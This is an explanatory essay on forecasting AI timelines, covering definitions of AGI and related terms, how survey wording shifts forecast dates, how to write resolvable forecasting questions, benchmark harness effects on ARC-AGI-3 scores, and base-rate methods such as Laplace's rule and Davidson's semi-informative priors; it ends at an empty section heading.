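# Forecasting when one organisation will produce an AI breakthrough that changes society

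## What such forecasts claim, and the terms they use

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to reach the public as a single sentence, such as "In ten to fifteen years, some company will make an AI breakthrough that changes society." Counting from December 2026, that means between the end of 2036 and the end of 2041. The sentence contains four predictions, about an event, a date, an actor and an effect, and a person could easily be right about one and wrong about the rest.

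The event being forecast is the company's "breakthrough", which could mean a program that does the work of an AI researcher, one that does every office job, or something much narrower, such as a system that designs drugs. These might arrive many years apart.

A forecast's claim depends heavily on how the speaker describes the organisation responsible. If the breakthrough happens at all, someone will achieve it first, probably a company, so saying "some company" adds very little to the claim. Naming a particular company adds a second forecast, about which one will be first, and that forecast can be wrong even if the date is exactly right.

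An AI system can exist inside a laboratory for some time before anyone outside notices a difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the policy research organisation RAND, mostly drafted by language models and checked by the researchers. It distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when products and workplaces use it widely, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. It gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because they are predicting different events.

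### A date is really a spread of dates

Someone who forecasts an event for "about 2040" almost always has a range of years in mind. The forecaster has, or should have, a probability for each year, and a few numbers can summarise them. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The 10% and 90% points are the dates by which the forecaster gives it a 10% and a 90% chance, and the period between them is an 80% interval. The yearly chance is the probability that the event happens in a particular year if it has not happened before then.

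Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 thinks the yearly chance of such a breakthrough is 5% and will stay at 5%. The probability that it has happened after *n* years is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This probability reaches 10% after about two years, around the start of 2029. It reaches 50% after thirteen and a half years, in the middle of 2040, and 90% after forty-five years, late in 2071.

If asked for a single number, this forecaster would answer "thirteen or fourteen years", in the middle of the everyday claim of "ten to fifteen years". The forecast gives a 40% chance that the event comes within ten years and a 46% chance that it takes more than fifteen, which leaves about 14% for the window itself. "Ten to fifteen years" is therefore a fair description of the centre of the forecast, but it will probably be wrong if taken as a literal prediction. Naming the company that will be first lowers the probability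 further. If four companies had equal chances of being first, whenever the event came, the chance that a given one of them did it inside the window would be a little over 3%.

Real spreads are lopsided too. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters whose good record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. These figures are averages over eight people. Six had median dates between 2034 and 2039, and the other two, at 2050 and 2060, pulled the average up to 2041. Two of the eight gave no 90% date because they thought a catastrophe might prevent human-level AI from ever happening.

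The standard way to handle that last complication is a conditional forecast, which applies only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example from a panel of AI experts whom the institute questioned in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that human-level AI (defined below) would exist before 2100. Assuming that it would, the panel put the chance of its arrival at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

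Anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' even-odds date has dropped the "if". Multiplying through by 80% turns the three figures into roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the panel reaches even odds outright somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between the two points puts it at about 2057. (This is rough. The 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and medians need not multiply neatly.)

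### Names for the event

The most common name for such a breakthrough is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasters agree on the general idea, but almost all of them define the exact test differently. Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a stricter standard. The system had to be on sale to the public, beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The event to be forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system existed.

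Samotsvety used a conversational test in which judges question an AI and some human volunteers. The judges honestly try to identify the AI, and the volunteers honestly try to prove that they are human. The volunteers come from the top 5% of the population for general knowledge and can consult experts. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the volunteers. An AI could presumably pass this test and still be bad at a job such as accounting.

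The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, and the survey's definition also requires the machines to be cheaper than human workers. Some older work used the same term for machines that can do most professions about as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard.

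Transformative AI differs from both because it is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some modellers define it numerically, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. It is the closest of these terms to "changes society", but it requires far more change than most people mean by that phrase.

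A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best existing level. There are only a handful, mainly because training such models takes so much compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems. To train a leading model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through it for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers along the way. This requires money, chips, electricity and experienced people. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, which amounts to a 64- to 125-fold increase over three years. Chips improve much more slowly, so a company that could just afford to train a leading model and then kept its budget flat would soon stop being a frontier developer.

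The order within the group changes quickly, though. Sarma and colleagues recount that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that briefly took top positions on capability tests before the next one overtook it. Forecasting that one of a few organisations will be first is much easier than forecasting which one.

### Forecasts as they stood in December 2026

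The earliest date in the table below comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, largely because of an outside estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development much.

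A forecast in this field is of little use without the date it was made. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, which takes the figure from an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years.

The remaining two forecasts are collective. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the site's AGI question gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. AI Impacts is a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* analyses the latest round. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives that round's median date for HLMI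 as 2042. The researchers answered in December 2024, so the figure was two years old by December 2026.

An asterisk marks a median date that falls ten to fifteen years after December 2026.

| Who | When stated | Event forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if there is no deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | 2026, after May | AGI, with no exact test | 2028 or 2029 (a personal estimate, not a stated median) |
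| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI by four tests, which include robotics | 2033 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI that passes the demanding conversation test | 2041 * |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

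The only row with an asterisk is the oldest forecast, from a January 2023 meeting of Samotsvety's forecasters, who may no longer give 2041 as their date. Eli Lifland contributed to that exercise and is now the lead author of the 2027 forecast, although that forecast is for a different event. A forecast horizon is the number of years between the day of the forecast and the date in it. The horizon was eighteen years for Samotsvety and the AI Impacts survey, about seven for Metaculus, twenty-four for the expert panel, and three or less for Hassabis and the AI Futures Project. So none of the six forecasts put the median date ten to fifteen years away at the time.

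The average of the six dates is about 2037, at the early edge of the window. This average has no clear meaning, even though "about ten years" seems to agree with the everyday claim, because the rows forecast different events. One row covers a single occupation, AI research. Another covers every task that people do, and the panel's covers all desk work, with a limit on cost and a vote at the end. The choice of event can change the date by decades, since the researchers who gave 2042 for HLMI gave 2098 for the automation of all occupations.

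Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, rather than from different definitions. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

None of the rows is a forecast of which company will be first, or of the effect on society. The closest to a forecast of the effect comes from another question the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, about how AI would compare with earlier technologies by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. That adds up to a 70% chance of something at least as big as electricity, by a date inside the ten-to-fifteen-year window and a decade before the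 panel's median date for AGI. These experts evidently think AI can change society a great deal without a single breakthrough like AGI, and without one company being responsible.

Getting from the everyday sentence to a forecast that somebody could check takes a forecaster through these steps:

1. Write the claim as a question, with tests that will settle whether the event has happened.
2. Find a base rate, meaning how often comparable events have happened, and start from that probability.
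3. Extend the measured trends in what AI systems can do.
4. Model how far AI speeds up AI research, since this could bend the trends.
5. Compare the result with the views of experts, forecasting crowds and company leaders, allowing for the biases of each.
6. Test the particular reasons that people give for ten to fifteen years.
7. Add the delay between a capability in a laboratory and its effects across society.
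8. Estimate separately which organisation will be first.
9. Combine all of this into one spread of dates, score it as events come in, and revise it.

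## Writing the claim as a question that can be settled

A forecast can be checked only if it has resolution criteria, the tests that decide whether the event has happened. These are quick to write for the weather or share prices, because somebody publishes the answer every day. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes writing and settling forecasting questions as laborious, and notes that earlier attempts to automate the work relied on recurring data of that kind. Nobody publishes a daily figure for breakthroughs, so the forecaster has to decide in advance what would count as one and who would judge.

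### Which stage the date refers to

The date in a forecast can refer to any of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish: when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, or when it measurably affects society, which they call transformation.

Each stage is hard to observe for a different reason. Benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) can show that a system does narrow tasks well, but broad ability in the real world is much harder to verify in a laboratory. Deployment is more visible, but a company may hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons, so a launch date reveals little about when the ability first existed. Transformation shows up in official statistics, but these rarely identify its cause.

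Some frameworks instead set a threshold on inputs, such as the compute used in training. Sarma and colleagues consider this a crude supplement, because the same amount of compute can produce quite different abilities and developers can game the threshold.

The everyday claim gives one date for two stages: capability, when a company "makes" the breakthrough, and transformation, when the breakthrough "changes society". If a company built the system in 2038 and the economy changed in 2048, the speaker could say the forecast was right and a critic could say it was wrong, because the claim doesn't specify which stage the date refers to.

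### How far wording moves the date

The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the best evidence that small changes of wording matter. The median date was 2047 among respondents asked about HLMI, which covers every task. It was 2116 among those asked about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

These ought to be nearly the same event, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Both dates are for capability, since both of the survey's definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but that requirement can't explain a long gap between two dates for capability.

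The survey paper does not identify the cause of the 69-year gap, but it points to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation first had to give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking hard about the job that is most difficult to automate probably makes people more cautious in their forecasts for all jobs.

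The form of the question made a large difference even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents were given a list of years and asked for the probability by each one, and the other half were given probabilities and asked for the years. The wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years in the group given years and 17 years in the group given probabilities. That 17-year gap is more than three times the width of the "ten to fifteen years" window.

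Newspaper readers are more likely to see the earlier dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds evidence that the results for tasks have received far more coverage than those for occupations.

### Three definitions of AGI, and one forecast without any

The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have both written AGI questions with explicit tests. Metaculus has two. It used to call the easier one *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and now calls it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The prediction site Manifold reproduces the harder one in full in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

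| | Forecasting Research Institute | Metaculus, "weakly general" | Metaculus, "general", in Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No test | Pass for human in a chat of the standard that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass for human over two hours of text, images and audio, with judges trying to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and work | Beat a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on 90% of useful tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US school-leavers' exam | 90% on average, and at least 75% in each subject, on a large question set; 90% on interview-level programming problems |
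| Other skills | None | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Sale and cost | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No condition | No condition |
| What settles it | More than half of an expert panel agree | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developer; three people vote if there is a dispute | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a vote of three people |

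An AI lawyer and accountant with no robot body could meet the institute's definition but fail the model car test in the "general" question. A system could also pass every test in the right-hand column and still be too expensive to employ, or very bad at a job that takes a month. At one point in 2025, Metaculus users forecast the "weakly general" system for November 2027 and the "general" one for June 2033.

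Sarma and colleagues suspect that question-writers on such sites unintentionally make forecast dates earlier. To make AGI checkable, the writers have to reduce it to a few concrete tests, which are easier to satisfy than the broad idea that survey respondents have in mind.

The institute avoids narrowing its question by letting a panel decide the answer, but forecasters are then predicting what panellists will think. Such forecasts are easy to misreport. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, about the same panel, at first presented one result as an ordinary probability, and the institute corrected it after critics objected. The average expert had predicted that, by 2030, 23% of panellists would say that AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. An expert who was sure of the 23% figure would also be sure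 that most of the panel would choose something else.

The institute's AGI question has a smaller mistake of this kind. A footnote summarises the standard as beating "the top human performance", which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

Under a loose enough definition, AGI may already exist, which would leave nothing to forecast. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of the researchers said that it already existed. The sample is small, but a prominent forecast from the same month still put AGI in the future.

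*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the State of AI Report, an annual review published on 8 October, lists nine predictions that the report's team will grade a year later. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents, which a reader could easily check. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI or specify a test or a judge. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus forecast the opposite in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, writing that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. The two sides would have to agree on a test before anyone could judge which forecast was right.

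### What "breakthrough" and "one organisation" leave open

The same team has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counted 33 of them, or 48%, as hits. Six of the 69 predicted a breakthrough by a named company or by a laboratory in China, and four of those were hits. Six is too few to prove anything, but another grader, reading "breakthrough" differently, could have reversed at least two of the verdicts. The team credited DeepMind with a "major research breakthrough in the physical sciences" for three papers in mathematics and materials science. It gave Facebook a miss in augmented and virtual reality with the comment "Nothing major in 3D computer vision."

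A prediction about Google was different because it gave the grader something to count. It said that a breakthrough in quantum computing would lead to at least five new start-ups in quantum machine learning. The team found about four and marked the prediction partly right.

One way to define "breakthrough" is to compare the discovery with those that win a prize. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI developer Anthropic, asked whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among US adults, 39% expected this, as did 91% of Anthropic's own staff. "Nobel-level" is a better term than "breakthrough", but somebody would still have to decide which discoveries qualify, and the Nobel committees often take decades to recognise one.

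"One organisation" is also unclear, because the date an organisation gets there could be the day its system first works internally, the day a few customers receive it, or the day anyone can buy it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, describes access for a limited set of organisations first and for paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A gap of days or weeks hardly matters to a forecast for 2040, but it could easily change which organisation counts as first, since four developers overtook one another within 25 days in late 2025.

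The forecaster also has to write a rule for whether a company's breakthrough counts as its owner's or investor's too. Microsoft, for example, put a further $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, and its Azure service sells access to Astra, so a breakthrough at OpenAI could be credited to both companies. A Metaculus question on who will develop the first AGI lists Alphabet as a possible answer, so the parent company would get the credit for work at Google DeepMind.

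### A claim and a score

It also matters whether the forecast is about a company claiming success or somebody else confirming it. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* was only about claims, and it resolved No. The site's users had put the chance at about 1% during the year.

A question like this is easy to settle because anyone can search for the announcement. But it measures what companies choose to announce, and a company might claim AGI early to impress investors or keep quiet to avoid regulators. The two Metaculus questions in the table have the same weakness, because a "confident credible statement" by the developer can be enough to settle them.

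Independent test scores are better evidence, but they need careful criteria too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can carry over from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between moves, and software condensed the history when it grew long. Across both harnesses and six reasoning-effort settings, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%.

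Astra's higher score, 99.9%, spread fastest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared it with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. That 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, and the increase is still very large.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the same issue in July, arguing that Sol's low score came from the test set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach to keep the comparison fair. Both positions are reasonable, because ARC Prize is comparing models under equal conditions while OpenAI is measuring a product with the features it designed for it.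 But a forecast of "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would have been right under one set-up and wrong under the other.

Neither score settles whether Astra is AGI. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says on OpenAI's launch page that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, but ARC Prize writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, so a perfect score leaves most of that definition untested. TNW treats OpenAI's launch statements as an AGI claim. A 2026 edition of the Metaculus question would therefore have needed a rule about which statements count as an AGI claim.

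### The everyday claim, rewritten

"In ten to fifteen years, some company will make an AI breakthrough that changes society" becomes three questions. They start from December 2026 and use existing definitions where possible.

| | Capability | Social effect | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | When will AGI exist? | When will AI-era society look clearly different? | Which organisation will have built the AGI? |
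| Threshold | More than half of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agree that a system meets its definition | US labour force participation averages below 55% over a calendar year | The organisation trained the final model; a parent company stands for its subsidiaries; investors and cloud hosts do not count |
| Date | The day the institute publishes the result | The last day of that year | Void if the capability question has not resolved Yes by the end of 2041 |
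| Source | The institute's published results, or three judges named now if the panel has closed | The first annual figure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics | The same three judges, using public documents |
| Ties | Exactly half means no | Exactly 55% means no; later revisions do not count | The system that went on general sale first wins; joint developers, or systems launched the same day, share the credit |

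For both capability and social effect, the forecaster gives a probability for each of three periods: before 2037, from 2037 to 2041, and later or never. The everyday claim is right only if both events fall in the middle period. For identity, the forecaster divides 100% among the companies on a list and "other".

The 55% threshold is a judgement. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* covers a study in which economists expected participation, then about 61.9%, to fall to 59.3% by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. An ageing population also lowers participation, so the threshold has to be well below any level that ageing would probably produce by 2041. Averaging over a year filters out a brief shock.

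The social question still cannot show that AI was the cause, and it would miss an AI that cured major diseases while everyone kept their jobs. A forecaster who cares about medicine should add a fourth question, about mortality. Broadening the employment question to include "or some comparable benefit" would make it vague again, like the original claim.

### Signs that nobody will be able to score a forecast

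- It has no starting date. A speaker can repeat "ten to fifteen years" every year for a lifetime without ever being wrong.
- It has no probability. Tom's Guide's headline that human-level AI "could arrive by 2028" is compatible with its never arriving.
- It depends on a matter of taste. The State of AI team once predicted that deep learning would "dominate the discussion", and marked this partly right with the comment that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".
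- It gives examples instead of criteria. The team predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead on "a major leaderboard", with two examples in brackets. It counted a hit when the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a single ranking for web development.
- It joins several events without saying whether all of them must happen. A prediction that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would strike the order down earned half a mark, for an order that targeted those laws through lawsuits and funding.
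- The forecaster is the only judge. Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and he may well be right, but a score from someone with no stake in the answer would be worth more.

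## Starting from a base rate

The capability question from the last section was how likely AGI is to arrive before 2037, between 2037 and 2041, or later or never. A forecaster can make a first estimate without looking at any AI system. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI began at Dartmouth College. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much compute they use, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what chance this person should give to AGI arriving in the coming years.

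A forecaster who starts from a base rate temporarily sets aside the best evidence, which is about current systems, to choose a starting probability before impressive demonstrations or embarrassing failures can influence it. The forecaster then adds that evidence, and anyone can see how far it changed the probability.

The simplest base rate is useless here because it would mean that AGI will never arrive. By the strict definitions, AGI has not arrived in any of the 70 years since 1956, which gives a rate of 0 in 70.

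### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Sevilla and Erdil, in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, describe his answer as an invaluable tool for forecasters, who use it to estimate base rates. For AGI it goes like this:

1. Assume that every year has the same chance of success, *p*, and that nobody knows what *p* is.
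2. Before the first year, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
3. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1).
4. In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
5. Divide the result of step 4 by the result of step 3. After *n* failed years, the chance of no success in the next *m* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

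With 70 failed years, the chance of no AGI in the next ten is 71/81, or 88%, which leaves 12% for AGI by the end of 2036. Over fifteen years the chance of no AGI is 71/86, or 83%, which leaves 17%. The chance that AGI first arrives between ten and fifteen years from now is therefore about 5%. The chance of AGI reaches 50% after another 71 years, late in the 2090s. In general, the rule gives a run of failures roughly even odds of doubling in length.

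### Why the plain rule gives too high a chance

The trouble is easiest to see in 1956, when *n* was zero and the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, points out that the same rule gives a 50% chance that the first US president would resign. Davidson's later note *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower that had stood for 19 years, and gets a 1 in 21 chance that the tower collapses within the next year.

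The error comes from step 2. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that this step makes a *p* between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than a *p* between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed. People knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects seldom succeed in any given year, and the rule doesn't account for this. Seventy years of failure have reduced the error but not removed it.

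The choice of time unit is a smaller problem. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the chance of AGI in the first ten years from 91% to 99%. For the ten years from December 2026, the same change raises the chance only from 12.3% to 12.5%.

### A lower starting chance

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule and replaces the 50%. He calls each attempt a trial, and the chance that the very first one succeeds the first-trial probability. If that is 1/*N*, the chance of no success in the next *m* trials, after *n* failures, is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule back. (A further setting controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Within the range Davidson finds reasonable, it changes his central result for 2036 by less than one percentage point.)

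The forecast now depends on *N*. Davidson chooses it using reference classes, which are sets of cases that resemble AGI in some way. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability, per year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
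| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | A 25% chance within 100 years, or more optimistically 50% within 50 years | 1/300, or 1/50 | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Perhaps two such changes in history, adjusted for the pace of progress | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten of them, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
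| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures gets a solution each year | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson chooses a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central figure of 1/300. At 1/300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given a 50% chance of AGI by 2255. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

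Putting 70 years without success into his formula gives these starting points for December 2026. Nobody knows the inputs precisely enough to justify the decimals, which are included only so that the rows add up.

| First-trial probability | Before 2037 | 2037–2041 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12.3% | 5.1% | 82.6% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 96.1% |
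| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 98.6% |

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd choice of trial because 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, counts as much as a year today, when many thousands do. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, or as a 1% increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI system so far. He uses percentages because each successive breakthrough tends to take more effort, and because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires.

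To get a first-trial probability for research effort, he assumes that the calendar-year figure was right for a typical field, where research grows 4.3% a year. AI research has grown at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so each year contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps as in a typical field. The 64 failed years up to 2020 then count as 159 years, and the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 count as 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. The extra future trials raise the chance by more than the extra past failures lower it, because at 1/300 early failures are not very surprising. The same calculation from December 2026 gives a 5% chance before 2037, about twice the calendar-year figure.

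To account for compute, Davidson estimates how much additional compute is equivalent to a doubling of research. He uses an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance 44-fold in seven years. Research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research seemed to be equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He then averages in estimates based on the computing done by brains and by evolution, and arrives at 15%.

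His results for AGI by 2036, as they stood in early 2021, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from about 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To get an overall figure, Davidson gives each definition a starting weight of 30%, keeps 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and lowers the weight of any version that had led him to expect AGI before 2020. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

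The 8% is out of date. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. However, compute has grown much faster than he assumed. In his central case, the largest training run in 2036 would use about 20,000 times as much compute as the largest in 2020. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, it had increased between 4,000-fold and 16,000-fold by the end of 2026. Nearly all the doublings he expected by 2036 would then have happened ten years early, without producing AGI.

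If compute keeps growing at that rate, though, his formula gives a chance of about 6% for the next five years alone, using the 1/300 figure and the five-to-one exchange rate. Counting calendar years instead gives just over 1%. The gap depends on whether developers can keep paying for such growth.

### Objections to the method

AGI belongs to many reference classes, and no data can show which is the right one. Davidson's reviewers suggested ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, as well as hard business problems and the growth of the world economy. The choice greatly affects the forecast. In his 2021 calendar-year figures, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/3000 gives 0.5%. His most informative class, eleven scientific and technological successes with a median time of 75 years, is biased because it leaves out the goals that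 nobody reached. He lowers his estimate to allow for this, and otherwise relies on the argument that several weak comparisons are better than one. That is a fair defence of using a range, but it gives no reason to trust the central figure very far.

The start date matters less at 1/300 than under plain Laplace. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises Davidson's 2021 result from 20% to 43% under plain Laplace, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% at 1/300. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut the figure to 0.2% if every year counted equally. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weights each year by measures such as economic growth, the whole period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the result is about 3%.

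A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chance for later ones. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, and progress does build on earlier progress. Davidson tested how much this matters by assuming that AGI needs several separate achievements, while holding the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed. Assuming two achievements raised the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and assuming a hundred raised it to 6.9%, because the change shifted probability from the early years to later ones.

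This reply works only for someone who doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. If three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of work, even Laplace's rule would give less than a 1% chance of completing all three by 2036.

Another argument is that the method makes AGI look too distant. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that if the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially, most of them will live shortly before AGI arrives, so someone asking today probably does too. This assumes that AGI will arrive. Followers of any fast-growing movement could also use this reasoning to conclude that their goal was near.

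The most serious objection to this method is that it ignores relevant evidence. Our isolated forecaster would give the same answer whether GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or zero on ARC-AGI-3. When Epoch AI compared published models of AI timelines, the three that relied on broad historical rates gave AGI or transformative AI an 8–11% chance by 2050. A model based on the computing done by brains and by evolution gave 47%. Epoch AI attributes the gap mostly to the long tails of the historical models, which give a lot of probability to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. When its staff weighted the models by how much they trusted them, Davidson's model got 28% and the brain-based one 50%.

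### When measurement should outweigh the base rate

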